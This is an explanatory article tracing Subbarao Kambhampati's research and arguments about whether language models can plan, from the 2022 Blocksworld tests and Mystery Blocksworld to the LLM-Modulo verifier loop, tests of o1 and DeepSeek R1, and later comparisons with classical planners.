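# Subbarao Kambhampati's changing views on planning and reasoning in language models, 2022 to 2025

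## Why did Kambhampati conclude in 2022 and 2023 that language models could not plan?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, works on automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal. He has served as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Large language models (LLMs), such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, are programs that have learned from a large amount of text to predict the next word. Since 2022 Kambhampati and his students have tested whether LLMs can plan, and he became known for saying that they cannot.

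The project grew out of a 2021 finding by Kambhampati's group that GPT-3 could extract plans from written descriptions fairly well compared with programs built for that job. The group wondered whether it could also make simple plans of its own. Kambhampati told the journalist Ben Dickson, in a 2022 interview carried by The Next Web, that it was "pretty spectacularly bad" when they tried this informally. Other researchers were meanwhile announcing that LLMs were "zero-shot reasoners", able to reason through a problem without first seeing worked examples, so the group decided to check the claim.

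### Planning problems and Blocksworld

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of allowed actions. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. An action *a* is executable in state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it leads to the new state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A solution is a sequence of actions that can be executed in order from the initial state and ends in a state containing the goal. A program can therefore check any proposed plan by stepping through it.

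Researchers write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and conventional search programs called classical planners solve them. The field's favourite toy example is Blocksworld, in which a hand restacks coloured blocks one at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, unstack it from another block or stack it on another block. To pick up a block, for instance, the hand must be empty, and the block must be on the table with nothing on it.

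In June 2022 Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues published *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, the group's first paper on the question. It includes a very simple problem that GPT-3 got wrong. The blue block is on the orange one, the red and yellow blocks are on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to be holding the blue block with everything else left where it is. This takes one action, unstacking blue from orange. GPT-3 began by unstacking blue from red, although blue was not on red, then put blue down, picked up red and stacked it on orange. The prompt had included a solved problem with the same starting position, and the first line of that solution was the correct answer.

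### GPT-3 in 2022

The group built its tests so that nobody had to judge whether a plan looked sensible. A program generates random starting arrangements and goals in PDDL, and templates turn each fact and action into an English sentence. The prompt gives all the rules of Blocksworld, a solved example and a new problem, so a solver needs no outside knowledge of blocks. Another program converts the model's reply back into PDDL, and a plan validator called VAL executes it.

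GPT-3, in its plain "Davinci" version, solved 3 of 500 problems when asked for any working plan and 1 of 500 when asked for an optimal one. It solved none of the 500 problems like the blue-block one, where the whole answer was the start of the example plan, and none that required a new plan after something went wrong midway.

GPT-3 scored best when it could simply copy the example's plan. It got 77.4% right when the new problem was the example with the goal's facts reordered. That fell to 22% when the goal for the same problem listed every fact about the final arrangement. In the failure the paper prints from this test, GPT-3 copied the four correct actions and then added four more, the first of which was impossible. Some of these failures were probably due as much to a raw text-completion model's tendency to keep writing past the answer as to poor planning.

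### GPT-4 and the renamed blocks

GPT-4 arrived in March 2023 amid much larger claims. That month Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research gave a talk at MIT called "Sparks of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Newport (2024) recounts in *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters* that Bubeck told the audience that anyone who cares about solving problems and thinking abstractly has "to call GPT-4 intelligent", but also showed it getting simple arithmetic wrong. Kambhampati's group returned to its tests with block-stacking problems.

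*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2023 NeurIPS paper by Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the retest. The group tested each model once on 600 Blocksworld problems of three to five blocks, with the models set to give their most likely answer. GPT-3 solved 1% and GPT-4 about 34%. GPT-4 might have done better because it worked from the rules, or because its training data contained so much text about stacking blocks, possibly including the group's own test problems on GitHub, that it could often get the right answer by producing one that looked likely.

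To separate these, the group changed the words but kept the problem the same. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and the fact that the hand is empty becomes "harmony". A more extreme version replaces the names with random strings of letters and digits. The prompt still states every rule, and a classical planner performs exactly as before because it never used the meanings of the words. Drew McDermott had introduced such disguised problems to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners did not rely on knowledge of a particular domain.

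Out of 600 problems in each row, with prompts in English, the models solved:

| | GPT-3, one example | GPT-4, one example | GPT-4, no example | GPT-4, example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 6 | 206 | 210 | 214 |
| Mystery Blocksworld, misleading words | 0 | 26 | 1 | 54 |
| Mystery Blocksworld, random strings | 1 | 12 | 0 | not run |

With misleading words, GPT-4's score fell from about 34% to 4.3% when the prompt included an example, and to 0.16% when it didn't. The last column shows results from prompts whose example gave the state of the blocks before and after every action. Valmeekam and colleagues saw no significant improvement with these prompts. That is a fair reading of the ordinary Blocksworld results, but the score on the misleading version doubled, from 26 to 54, even though remembered block-stacking should have helped least on that version.

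Several smaller findings suggested that GPT-4 was not planning. Given an example, it solved 206 Blocksworld problems in English but only 75 when the same problems were written in PDDL, even though PDDL states them more exactly. When Kambhampati's group graded GPT-4's plans ignoring all preconditions and all the facts that actions delete, about 39% still did not reach the goal. In a second domain, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, GPT-4 solved 28 of 200 problems.

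The group also fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on 1,000 other Blocksworld problems with their solutions. It then solved 122 of the 600 problems, about 20%, up from 6. The paper calls this a limited effect, and Kambhampati later wrote that fine-tuning had brought no significant improvement. That understates the gain, but it is fair to criticize the model for still failing on about four in five problems after extra training on only that kind of problem.

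For comparison, fifty people received the same rules, a solved example and a Blocksworld problem drawn at random from the 600. Thirty-nine of them (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were also optimal. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticized this baseline as too limited in a June 2024 comment on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a LessWrong post by eggsyntax (2024) that had used the Blocksworld results as evidence. He took the paper to mean that all fifty people worked on the same problem, and asked why the group had not given five problems to ten people each. The paper's wording could also mean that a problem was drawn separately for each person. A more serious limitation is that the baseline covers only ordinary Blocksworld, so we don't know how people would have done on the version with "attack" and "feast".

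The group combined its tests, including the disguised versions, into PlanBench, a set of about 26,250 prompts that other researchers could use to test their own models.

### The approximate-retrieval argument

Kambhampati explained his view in a September 2023 column for Communications of the ACM and in a revised version of March 2024. In the revised version, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) calls LLMs "n-gram models on steroids" because they learn to predict the next word from the words before it (an n-gram model predicts a word from a fixed number of preceding ones). Planning in general requires search, which means trying and discarding many combinations of actions, and he sees nothing in next-word training that would produce it. He thinks this training instead produces what he calls approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns exactly what was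 stored, an LLM rebuilds a probable text word by word from pieces of its training text, and this makes it both inventive and unreliable.

On this account, we can learn little from a correct answer alone. Kambhampati compares it to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who heard it may have had to think, but a good answer today mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. An LLM has been trained on more of these lists than any candidate has read. He therefore uses the renamed blocks problems, on which retrieval will not help.

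He also has an explanation for the many papers that reported planning in LLMs. Planning requires knowing which actions exist and what they do, and then assembling them so that one step does not undo another. LLMs are good at supplying the knowledge. An LLM asked for a wedding plan returns a sensible list, and any clashes between its steps go unnoticed because nobody executes the list as written. In other studies, a person kept prompting the model until the plan was correct, and Kambhampati credits that person for the result.

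The renaming result is strong evidence against the claim that GPT-4 had acquired a general ability to reason. A system that worked from the stated rules would have scored about the same on both versions, so most of GPT-4's correct plans must have depended on associations it had learned in training for words like "stack" and "table". Larger LLMs did not quickly close the gap. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), a later paper from the group, the best LLM scored 62.6% on ordinary Blocksworld, while none reached 5% on the disguised version.

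The drop in performance after renaming is weaker evidence for retrieval in particular. Kambhampati's group took it as a sign of pattern matching, but Silver, Hariprasad and colleagues at MIT drew a different conclusion from a similar drop, reported in *PDDL Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2022). In each of 18 domains, they gave Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on computer code, two solved problems and ten new ones. It solved 17% of the new problems on average with ordinary names and 7% when random English words replaced them. They reasoned that changing the names would not affect a system that merely continued patterns in the prompt, so Codex must have been drawing on what the words mean.

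The disagreement is partly verbal, since Silver and colleagues meant patterns in the prompt and Kambhampati means associations from the training data. But using the meaning of "unstack" to work out what to do next differs from recalling a similar plan, and a drop in performance after renaming is consistent with both. Kambhampati's experiment is better designed for his purpose because the Mystery Blocksworld prompts state all the rules. The MIT prompts did not, so renaming removed information that any solver would have needed.

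Greenblatt raised a different objection, that the disguised problems would be much harder for people too. The rules become sentences like "To perform Attack action, the following facts need to be true", followed by "Province object", "Planet object" and "Harmony". In reply, eggsyntax called the wording needlessly ungrammatical and the random-string version "absolutely horrendous for humans", and suspected that LLMs might do better with a disguise in normal English. If people's scores also fell steeply, the fall alone would be weak evidence that a solver cannot reason. Nobody in this exchange had the human scores. Still, a person could work through the disguised rules with pencil and paper, and GPT-4, which could also write out its steps, failed on 91% of the problems with misleading words.

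Kambhampati's step from "these models failed" to "LLMs cannot" rests on the claim that next-word training does not produce search. That claim is about what the training rewards, and it does not settle which procedures a network may learn in order to predict well. Newport made a similar argument from architecture, writing that these models are "static and feedforward" and so cannot iterate. A reader answered that each word a model produces goes back in as input for the next, which is a loop. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* similarly cites a theoretical result that transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, are in principle capable of general though bounded reasoning when they write out intermediate steps. These objections do not show that GPT-4 could plan, but they do mean that a claim of impossibility would need a proof, and Kambhampati offered test scores and a plausible explanation.

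Kambhampati's standard of evidence also makes his claim hard to overturn. If fine-tuning raises the score, he says it has only turned planning into retrieval. If a new model does better on an old test, the test may have been in its training data. Only a high score on unfamiliar problems would count, and publishing the problems makes them familiar. Kambhampati (2023) acknowledged this in an April 2023 thread on X (then Twitter), observing that his group was making its disguised problems available to GPT-4's successors by releasing them, and that telling reasoning from memory would take ever harder tests. He is entitled to ask for a procedure that is correct in principle and not just often right, but models could make a great deal of practical progress without meeting that standard or changing his mind.

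### From benchmark to slogan

In 2022 the group had been more guarded. At the end of the June paper, it said it was not claiming that LLMs could never reason about actions, and it offered its tests to anyone who wanted to try other models. Kambhampati told The Next Web the same: "Rather than take a magisterial negative stand, we are providing a benchmark". He said people who believed that reasoning could emerge in LLMs were welcome to use it to prove their point.

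That paper was nonetheless titled *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, and Valmeekam and colleagues kept the title through a revision in April 2023. They changed it to the more neutral PlanBench for the final version that November. By then, the claim appeared in the argument instead of the title. The 2023 NeurIPS paper says its human baseline confirms that LLMs cannot plan on their own, even in a simple domain.

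That last condition matters because, in the same paper, GPT-4 repaired many of its failed plans once a checking program pointed out the errors. In the April thread, Kambhampati stressed that his criticism applied only to LLMs planning by themselves, a limit that the phrase "can't plan" leaves out. He ended the 2023 column by saying that there is no need to ascribe "fake" reasoning abilities to LLMs, and in the 2024 essay he softened "fake" slightly to "questionable".

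### How others received it

Kambhampati announced the first results on X on 22 June 2022, writing that "off-the-shelf #GPT3 is pretty bad at these". Dickson went further in the press coverage, writing that the new problems "can't be cheated through pattern recognition". But less than a year later, GPT-4 was solving a third of the Blocksworld problems, and Kambhampati suspected it did so by pattern matching.

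Silver and colleagues, for example, accepted the result as "compelling evidence" and confirmed it (Codex solved none of their Blocksworld problems). They then tested other domains and found a few clear successes. In Gripper, which involves carrying balls from place to place, Codex solved every problem, including one that took 77 actions, and still solved 98% after the renaming. Every Gripper solution repeats the same five actions, so solving these problems means extending a pattern and requires no search. But Codex wrote correct plans in unfamiliar words, which one would not expect from a model that "can't plan".

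Kambhampati's own tone became mocking with GPT-4. In the April thread, he told anyone afraid of GPT-4 going rogue that a simple planning problem would snuff out its "AGI spark". In September 2023 a new GPT-3.5 model turned out to be surprisingly good at chess, so his students tested it on planning. *better at chess still sucks at planning* (2023) records his verdict that the model was still bad at planning. Some people thought the training that makes a model a polite chatbot might have damaged its planning ability. Kambhampati replied that the model apparently had no planning ability to begin with.

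Others were reaching similar views. In December 2023, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard described LLMs as something like fuzzy, compressed search engines, and said planning was what they most visibly lacked (quoted in Willison, 2023). For eggsyntax, the models' near-total failure on disguised blocks problems was among the strongest evidence that LLMs might lack general reasoning, against a default impression that GPT-4 obviously had it.

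In that discussion, a commenter called Violet Hour said that many of Kambhampati's examples were unfair to LLMs. One was a block-stacking question that he had given the *New York Times* as an example of a problem LLMs still failed at. Violet Hour found it needlessly hard to parse, reworded it, and got a correct answer from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Then eggsyntax tried the original wording, and Claude answered that correctly too. Violet Hour had some sympathy for the idea of approximate retrieval, but thought the Blocksworld examples provided only "limited evidence" for it.

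## What role did he propose for language models in planning?

The experiments that led Kambhampati to reject GPT-4 as a planner also suggested that its plans could serve as drafts. In 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's Blocksworld plans, right or wrong, to LPG, a planner that starts from a draft and repairs its flaws until the plan works. LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average when it started from GPT-4's draft, 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's drafts were no better than an empty plan. In a test with human planners, the 48 who saw GPT-4's suggestions did no better than the 49 who did not, and the groups did not differ significantly in time or mental effort.

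In February 2024 the group turned this into a general proposal, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that summer. They oppose the view that LLMs can plan and correct their own mistakes. They also oppose, as too pessimistic, the view that LLMs should only translate problems into formal notation for a conventional solver to solve, because they think this wastes what LLMs know. They compare an LLM to a "doddering know-it-all" who will offer knowledge on any subject but may be wrong, and ask how to plan reliably with such a helper.

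### The LLM-Modulo loop

The name comes from SAT Modulo Theories, a method in which a general logic solver works together with specialized ones. The loop runs as follows:

1. The LLM reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. The LLM, or a small program, rewrites the plan in the format that each critic needs.
3. The critics check the plan.
4. If a critic objects, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the LLM tries again. This is back-prompting.
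5. Once all the critics responsible for correctness accept the plan, it leaves the loop.

These "hard" critics check things like preconditions, deadlines and resources. For problems in PDDL, the critic can be the plan validator VAL, which is sound, meaning that it never accepts an incorrect solution. "Soft" critics judge style or the user's preferences. An LLM can be a soft critic because the guarantee of correctness does not depend on soft critics. A critic may report only that the plan is wrong, identify the first error, list every error, or suggest a replacement for part of the plan.

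VAL needs a PDDL description of the domain. The LLM can also draft this description, which a human expert then corrects once per domain. Users may also help fill in an incomplete problem. The proposal keeps people out of the repeated prompting, where Kambhampati had already suspected they were doing the planning themselves. He calls this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner.

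### What the loop guarantees

Every plan the loop returns is correct according to the domain description. If the description omits trucks' need for fuel, VAL will accept a plan that strands a truck. The loop may also fail to find a plan, because it can only accept plans the LLM proposes.

If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is zero, this probability stays zero however many tries are made. GPT-4 solved 14% of problems on its first try in Logistics, the domain with trucks and aeroplanes. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent tries would succeed with probability 1 − 0.86^15, or about 90%. At GPT-4's Blocksworld rate of 34%, the figure is over 99%.

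To test back-prompting, Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed in each domain and gave it up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the Blocksworld problems (82%), 35 of the Logistics problems (70%) and 5 of the Mystery Blocksworld problems (10%). Independent tries would match the first two results if each try had about an 11% chance of success in Blocksworld and 8% in Logistics. Fresh guesses might therefore have done as well, so these results don't show that GPT-4 used the criticism.

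The position paper presents 82% and 70% as GPT-4's scores with back-prompting, which understates how well the method worked. If the 50 problems were typical of GPT-4's failures, including the problems it solved on its first attempt would raise the totals to about 88% and 74%.

### Can an LLM check its own plans?

If LLMs could verify plans, the loop would need no outside critic. Many researchers expected LLMs to be able to do this because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Kambhampati's group replied that this reasoning applies to programs that search, but that the difficulty of a task should not affect a system that retrieves likely text.

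Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested the idea in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems in each of four domains: ordinary Blocksworld; a misleadingly worded version of Blocksworld; the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24; and graph colouring, in which linked points in a network must have different colours. GPT-4 either criticized its own answers or received criticism from a sound verifier, for up to 15 rounds. In a third arrangement, it received the original prompt up to 15 times without criticism, and the verifier picked out any correct answer.

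The table shows the percentage solved. The last column is what the formula gives for 15 independent tries at the one-try rate.

| | One try | GPT-4 criticizes itself | Verifier names first error | Same prompt, verifier picks | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 | 54 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 | 93 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 | over 99 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 46 |

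Self-criticism lowered GPT-4's score in three of the four domains. The model rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, so it often discarded a right answer and went on to a wrong one. But in ordinary Blocksworld it rejected only 15% of correct plans and accepted 19% of incorrect ones, and self-criticism raised its score from 40% to 55%. This result is an exception to the position paper's unqualified claim that LLMs cannot verify plans and so cannot improve by criticizing themselves.

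Stechly and colleagues also concluded that the content of the criticism mattered little, and that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. The graph colouring results fit that conclusion. In Blocksworld, however, GPT-4 solved 87% of problems when the verifier identified the first error and 60% when it only marked the plan as wrong, so GPT-4 could evidently use specific criticism in a familiar domain.

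Repeating the prompt did much worse than the formula predicts in all four domains. GPT-4's chance of success must therefore have varied widely between problems, and there must have been many it would hardly ever solve. On those problems, most of the plans a perfect verifier receives are wrong, and it can only reject them.

### Do worked examples teach a method?

Chain-of-thought prompting is another way to help an LLM. The prompt includes solved problems with every step explained. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested whether LLMs learn a general procedure from such examples. They used very easy Blocksworld problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the solver only has to read the goal from the bottom up.

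GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 such problems without examples. It solved 6.9% with a prompt that showed how to track the state in any PDDL problem, and 51.3% with one that taught a method for all of Blocksworld, which was to take everything apart and rebuild it. With a prompt that covered only this kind of stack, it solved 59.3%. The examples in this last prompt used short stacks, and accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew towards 20 blocks, although the procedure stayed the same.

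The paper states that only the most specific prompt came close to keeping the improvement. Its results contradict this, since 51.3% is close to 59.3%, and Claude 3 Opus scored higher with the general Blocksworld method (37.1%) than with the specific one (24.5%). The failure on taller stacks is better evidence that the models had not learned the procedure.

The group found similar failures outside planning. When GPT-4-Turbo had to join the last letters of a long list of words, worked examples helped it produce the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. It solved all 118 possible one-digit calculations with one-digit answers, yet failed on long expressions built from them. Stechly and colleagues inferred that errors in single steps did not cause these failures, though a step that is easy alone may still go wrong inside a long expression. The exception was tracking a coin through a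 series of flips, where accuracy stayed above 90% for up to 30 steps.

Researchers outside Kambhampati's group also found chain-of-thought prompting unsuitable for planning. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argues that it encourages a single line of steps, when planning may require exploring several and backtracking. Its assessment of what LLMs can do with other instructions is more optimistic than the group's.

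### Is the LLM worth including?

A classical planner solves all of these Blocksworld problems without an LLM. Kambhampati and colleagues raise this objection themselves and concede that a planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle. They answer that many real problems do not fit a planner's formal language. In NASA mission planning, for example, people and programs check a proposed plan from different perspectives, and each can at best report no objection. An LLM can draft plans for such cases because it accepts any problem that someone can describe.

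But these are also the cases where a sound verifier is hardest to get. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) objected that the framework does not explain how to obtain sound critics where no formal model exists. The position paper does say that an LLM can help an expert write the model, which saves labour, but the expert must still make sure the model is right. The guarantee also covers only the parts of the problem that the critics check.

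The loop did best in Blocksworld, where an LLM isn't needed, and worse in the position paper's travel-planning example. Travel requests came in ordinary English, and critics checked constraints such as the budget and the variety of attractions. The LLM helped list the critics needed and wrote the code for several of them. The best earlier prompting methods had succeeded on only 0.7% of requests with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The paper reports about six times the baseline performance after at most ten rounds, which is still only about 4%.

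Katz and colleagues at IBM Research proposed having the LLM write a search program instead. GPT-4 wrote one Python function that lists the states reachable from a given state and another that tests whether a state meets the goal. An ordinary search algorithm then used these functions to solve all 502 Blocksworld problems in their test set. Getting correct functions took 3.8 calls to GPT-4 on average, and the searches took under ten seconds in total. LLM-Modulo would need at least 502 calls, one for each problem. The search program can also establish that a problem has no solution, as it did for one of 1,362 Game of 24 problems.

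This method needed a person to check GPT-4's code, and its Blocksworld problems had only four or five blocks, so simple search could cover them. *Automating Thought of Search* (Cao, Katz and colleagues, 2025) replaced the person with automatic tests that send errors back to the LLM, and still reached 100% accuracy in every domain tried. This loop is much like LLM-Modulo's, except that it checks a program once instead of checking a new plan for every problem.

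Kambhampati would not recommend guessing plans for Blocksworld either. In his slides for an April 2024 talk, *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), he advises getting a domain model and using a planner to solve the problem. He mocks the alternative of having the planner solve a trillion problems to train GPT-4 to guess the answers. The IBM approach is the better use of an LLM where people can write the rules as code. The case for LLM-Modulo is strongest where they can write checks for a plan but not a complete model to search.

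### Did the proposal soften his view?

The proposal made his position sound more constructive but changed it little. "I come to leverage LLMs, not to lament them", he said in the April talk, but one slide put "can't plan" beside "can help planning". The 2023 paper had already called LLMs idea generators. Kambhampati's ICML tutorial, *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*, likewise covered their failures and then their "sane roles".

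The position paper went further than before in one respect, arguing that a system which takes constant time to produce each token, or piece of text, cannot be doing principled reasoning. An LLM would answer a yes-or-no question just as fast even if no procedure could be sure of settling it. That is a good argument against trusting an immediate answer, but an LLM can write out more steps, which is also the objection to Newport's argument. The paper's only reply, in a footnote, is that asking for steps changes the original prompt.

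The April slides also include some of the human results missing from the earlier debate about Mystery Blocksworld. Five people each tried one problem for $10, plus a $15 bonus if they solved it, and all five did. The sample is tiny, but the result is evidence against the suggestion that the strange wording makes the problems unreasonable for people.

### How others received it

The position paper grew partly out of Kambhampati's talks and Twitter threads. According to its acknowledgments, the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Tom Dietterich and Dan Weld were among those who gave feedback and encouragement. Analytics India Magazine likened his idea of LLMs as "guessers" to LeCun's plans for autonomous machine intelligence.

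Kambhampati's criticism of LLMs received more attention than his proposal for using them. In July 2024 he gave a long interview to Machine Learning Street Talk. The interview's summary mentioned his support for combining LLMs with external verifiers, but the video was titled *CHATGPT DOESN'T REASON! (Top scientist bombshell)* (2024) and the audio version *LLMs don't reason, they memorize* (2024). The discussion of LLM-Modulo began 79 minutes in.

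Some listeners found him very convincing, and one thought he made the case better than LeCun. Others offered counterexamples. One said Claude had decoded a biography written in a letter-shifting cipher, with three different shifts, without being told any of them. The listener thought memory could not explain this.

Systems with a similar design were already producing results when the proposal appeared. The position paper cites Google DeepMind's FunSearch, in which an LLM proposes programs and an evaluator scores them, and AlphaGeometry, which pairs a language model with a symbolic reasoning program. These earlier systems support the design but are not examples of others adopting his framework. The paper also remarks that researchers in automated programming had kept to this approach because they had no ready-made solver to use instead.

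## What did he conclude about o1, and how have later models done?

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, which are reasoning models, meaning they are trained to write a long run of hidden text before answering. Until then, the best way Kambhampati's group knew to get reliable plans from an LLM was to put it in a loop with a verifier. The group published its first tests of the new models about a week after their release, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (LRM means Large Reasoning Model). In October, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) added scheduling problems and more planning domains in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, and put o1 into the verifier loop.

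### The scores

The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved with no worked example in the prompt. The last column is for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues added R1 in the journal version of the study, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (2025). The R1 scores here come from the leaderboard in the group's code repository, *LLMs and Planning*.

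| | Best LLM | o1-mini | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (600) | 62.6 | 56.6 | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| Mystery Blocksworld, misleading words (600) | 0.8 | 19.1 | 52.8 | 43.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld, new random strings (600) | 0 | 3.5 | 37.3 | 25.8 |
| Long Blocksworld problems (110) | not listed | 10 | 23.6 | 53.6 |

The group wrote the random-string problems from scratch in case o1 had been trained on the published Mystery Blocksworld, and o1-preview still solved 224 of them. It also solved 94% of 200 Logistics problems and 52% of a newly disguised version.

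OpenAI's o1-mini did worse than Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B on ordinary Blocksworld, but it solved 115 of the problems with misleading words, while LLaMA solved 5. Better recall of familiar block-stacking would not produce that pattern. GPT-4, by contrast, solved only 10% of the misleading problems even when the group gave it a key for translating the words back into ordinary ones. LLMs translate well, so a model that could combine translating with planning should have gained much more from the key.

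### What o1 still got wrong

The long problems in the last row had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. Most of the 26 that o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28 steps. Occasional slips, equally likely at every step, cannot explain such a steep fall in accuracy. Even if every standard problem had taken only two steps and every long one 40, o1-preview would still have solved about 0.978^20, or 64%, of the long ones.

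The test may have exaggerated the drop, however. o1-preview seemed to hit a limit on its hidden text, which the group thought might be lowering its score. The long problems were also written in PDDL, while the standard ones were in English, and that change alone had cut GPT-4's Blocksworld score by more than half.

The group also tested a claim OpenAI's Noam Brown made at o1's launch, that the model could recognize problems with no solution. It added an impossible condition to the goals of 100 small Blocksworld problems. o1-preview recognized 27 as unsolvable, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19, and wrote a full plan for the other 54. On problems written with random strings, it recognized only 16% and wrongly called 11.5% of solvable problems impossible. This was an improvement on earlier models, which had generally recognized none, but o1-preview would still be little use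 to someone who needed to certify, for example, that no attack on a computer network could succeed.

o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 problems, against $1.80 for GPT-4, partly because OpenAI charges for the hidden text. The first round of o1 tests cost the group $1,897.55. An ordinary Blocksworld problem took o1-preview 40 seconds on average, and one with random strings took 111. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem in the standard sets in a fraction of a second each. That is a good reason not to use o1 for stacking blocks, but it has no bearing on whether o1 can plan.

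### o1 with a verifier

In the verifier loop, o1's score on the long Blocksworld problems rose from 23.6% to 98.2%. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, it rose from 12.7% to 43.6%. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that reasoning models could replace LLMs as the source of plans in LLM-Modulo, and would be better but still fallible.

The Blocksworld result also shows that o1 could solve long problems, despite its original score of 23.6%, but that it usually needed more than one attempt and feedback when a plan failed. The verifier only checks and criticizes plans, so o1 itself must have written the correct plans for 108 of the 110 problems.

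The group also used the loop to question o1's price. In calendar scheduling, which means finding a meeting time that works for everyone, a cheap LLM paired with a verifier beat o1-mini. The journal version uses this result to argue that other ways of spending the same money can do just as well. But calendar scheduling suits the loop unusually well, because there are few possible times to propose and a short program can check each one.

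### Was o1 a new kind of model?

The group wrote that earlier LLMs were more or less approximate retrievers, while o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner" and "fundamentally different in nature". Because o1 therefore didn't count as an LLM, its much better results didn't contradict the claim that "LLMs can't plan".

OpenAI had revealed little about how o1 worked, so the group guessed by analogy with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo learned partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and training strengthens whatever leads to success. It also looked ahead through possible moves before choosing one. The group suggested that the "moves" in o1 might be pieces of reasoning text. Training on many artificial problems would teach the model which pieces tend to lead to right answers. When a user asked a question, o1 might try several continuations before settling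 on one.

OpenAI researchers confirmed the part about training in a talk posted that October, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). They described using reinforcement learning to develop o1's reasoning, including breaking problems into smaller steps and correcting errors. The part about trying out continuations is more doubtful. Kambhampati was still discussing it in January 2025, on Machine Learning Street Talk's *Do o1 models search?* (2025), but R1 achieved scores broadly similar to o1's by writing a single run of text, one token at a time, with no separate search program.

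Kambhampati had some good reasons to separate o1 from LLMs. He had always blamed their failures on next-word training, and o1 had undergone another kind of training. OpenAI had announced "a new level of AI capability" and restarted its model numbering at 1. He also gave o1 credit for its scores on unfamiliar problems, though he could have said that its extra training had merely turned planning into retrieval, as he had said of fine-tuning.

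DeepSeek's models later allowed a more direct comparison, since R1 and the ordinary LLM DeepSeek V3 share a base model. On its page *Planning on Mystery Blocksworld*, the benchmark tracker Wizwand lists April 2026 scores of 10.3% for V3 and 79.7% for an updated R1. The tracker gives few details of the test, but the gap is so large that the reasoning training must have made a real difference.

However, the group's earlier arguments were not only about next-word training. One was that a model that spends constant time on each token cannot do principled reasoning. That applies to R1 too, yet R1 solved a quarter of the random-string problems. The group could reply that approximate reasoning isn't principled, but the argument would then be little help in predicting how well such a system will plan.

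Most people also understood "LLM" more broadly, as OpenAI did when it used the term for o1 in the title of its talk. To anyone who read "LLMs can't plan" as a verdict on language models in general, a score of 97.8% on the group's original test was a clear counterexample. The new label narrowed the slogan to the claim that language models without reasoning training plan badly. The evidence supports that claim, but many people had taken the slogan to mean more than that.

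### Later models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), who were outside Kambhampati's group, ran a tougher test in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition, including some Blocksworld problems with hundreds of blocks. The models received each problem in PDDL and could not use tools. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205 problems, R1 solved 157 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 155. LAMA, a strong classical planner limited to 30 minutes per problem, solved 204.

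GPT-5 matched LAMA overall because of two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 83 of 90 problems and LAMA solved 33. In the other six domains, LAMA solved 171 problems and GPT-5 solved 122. In the 2026 revision, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 problems, and the best planner solved 234.

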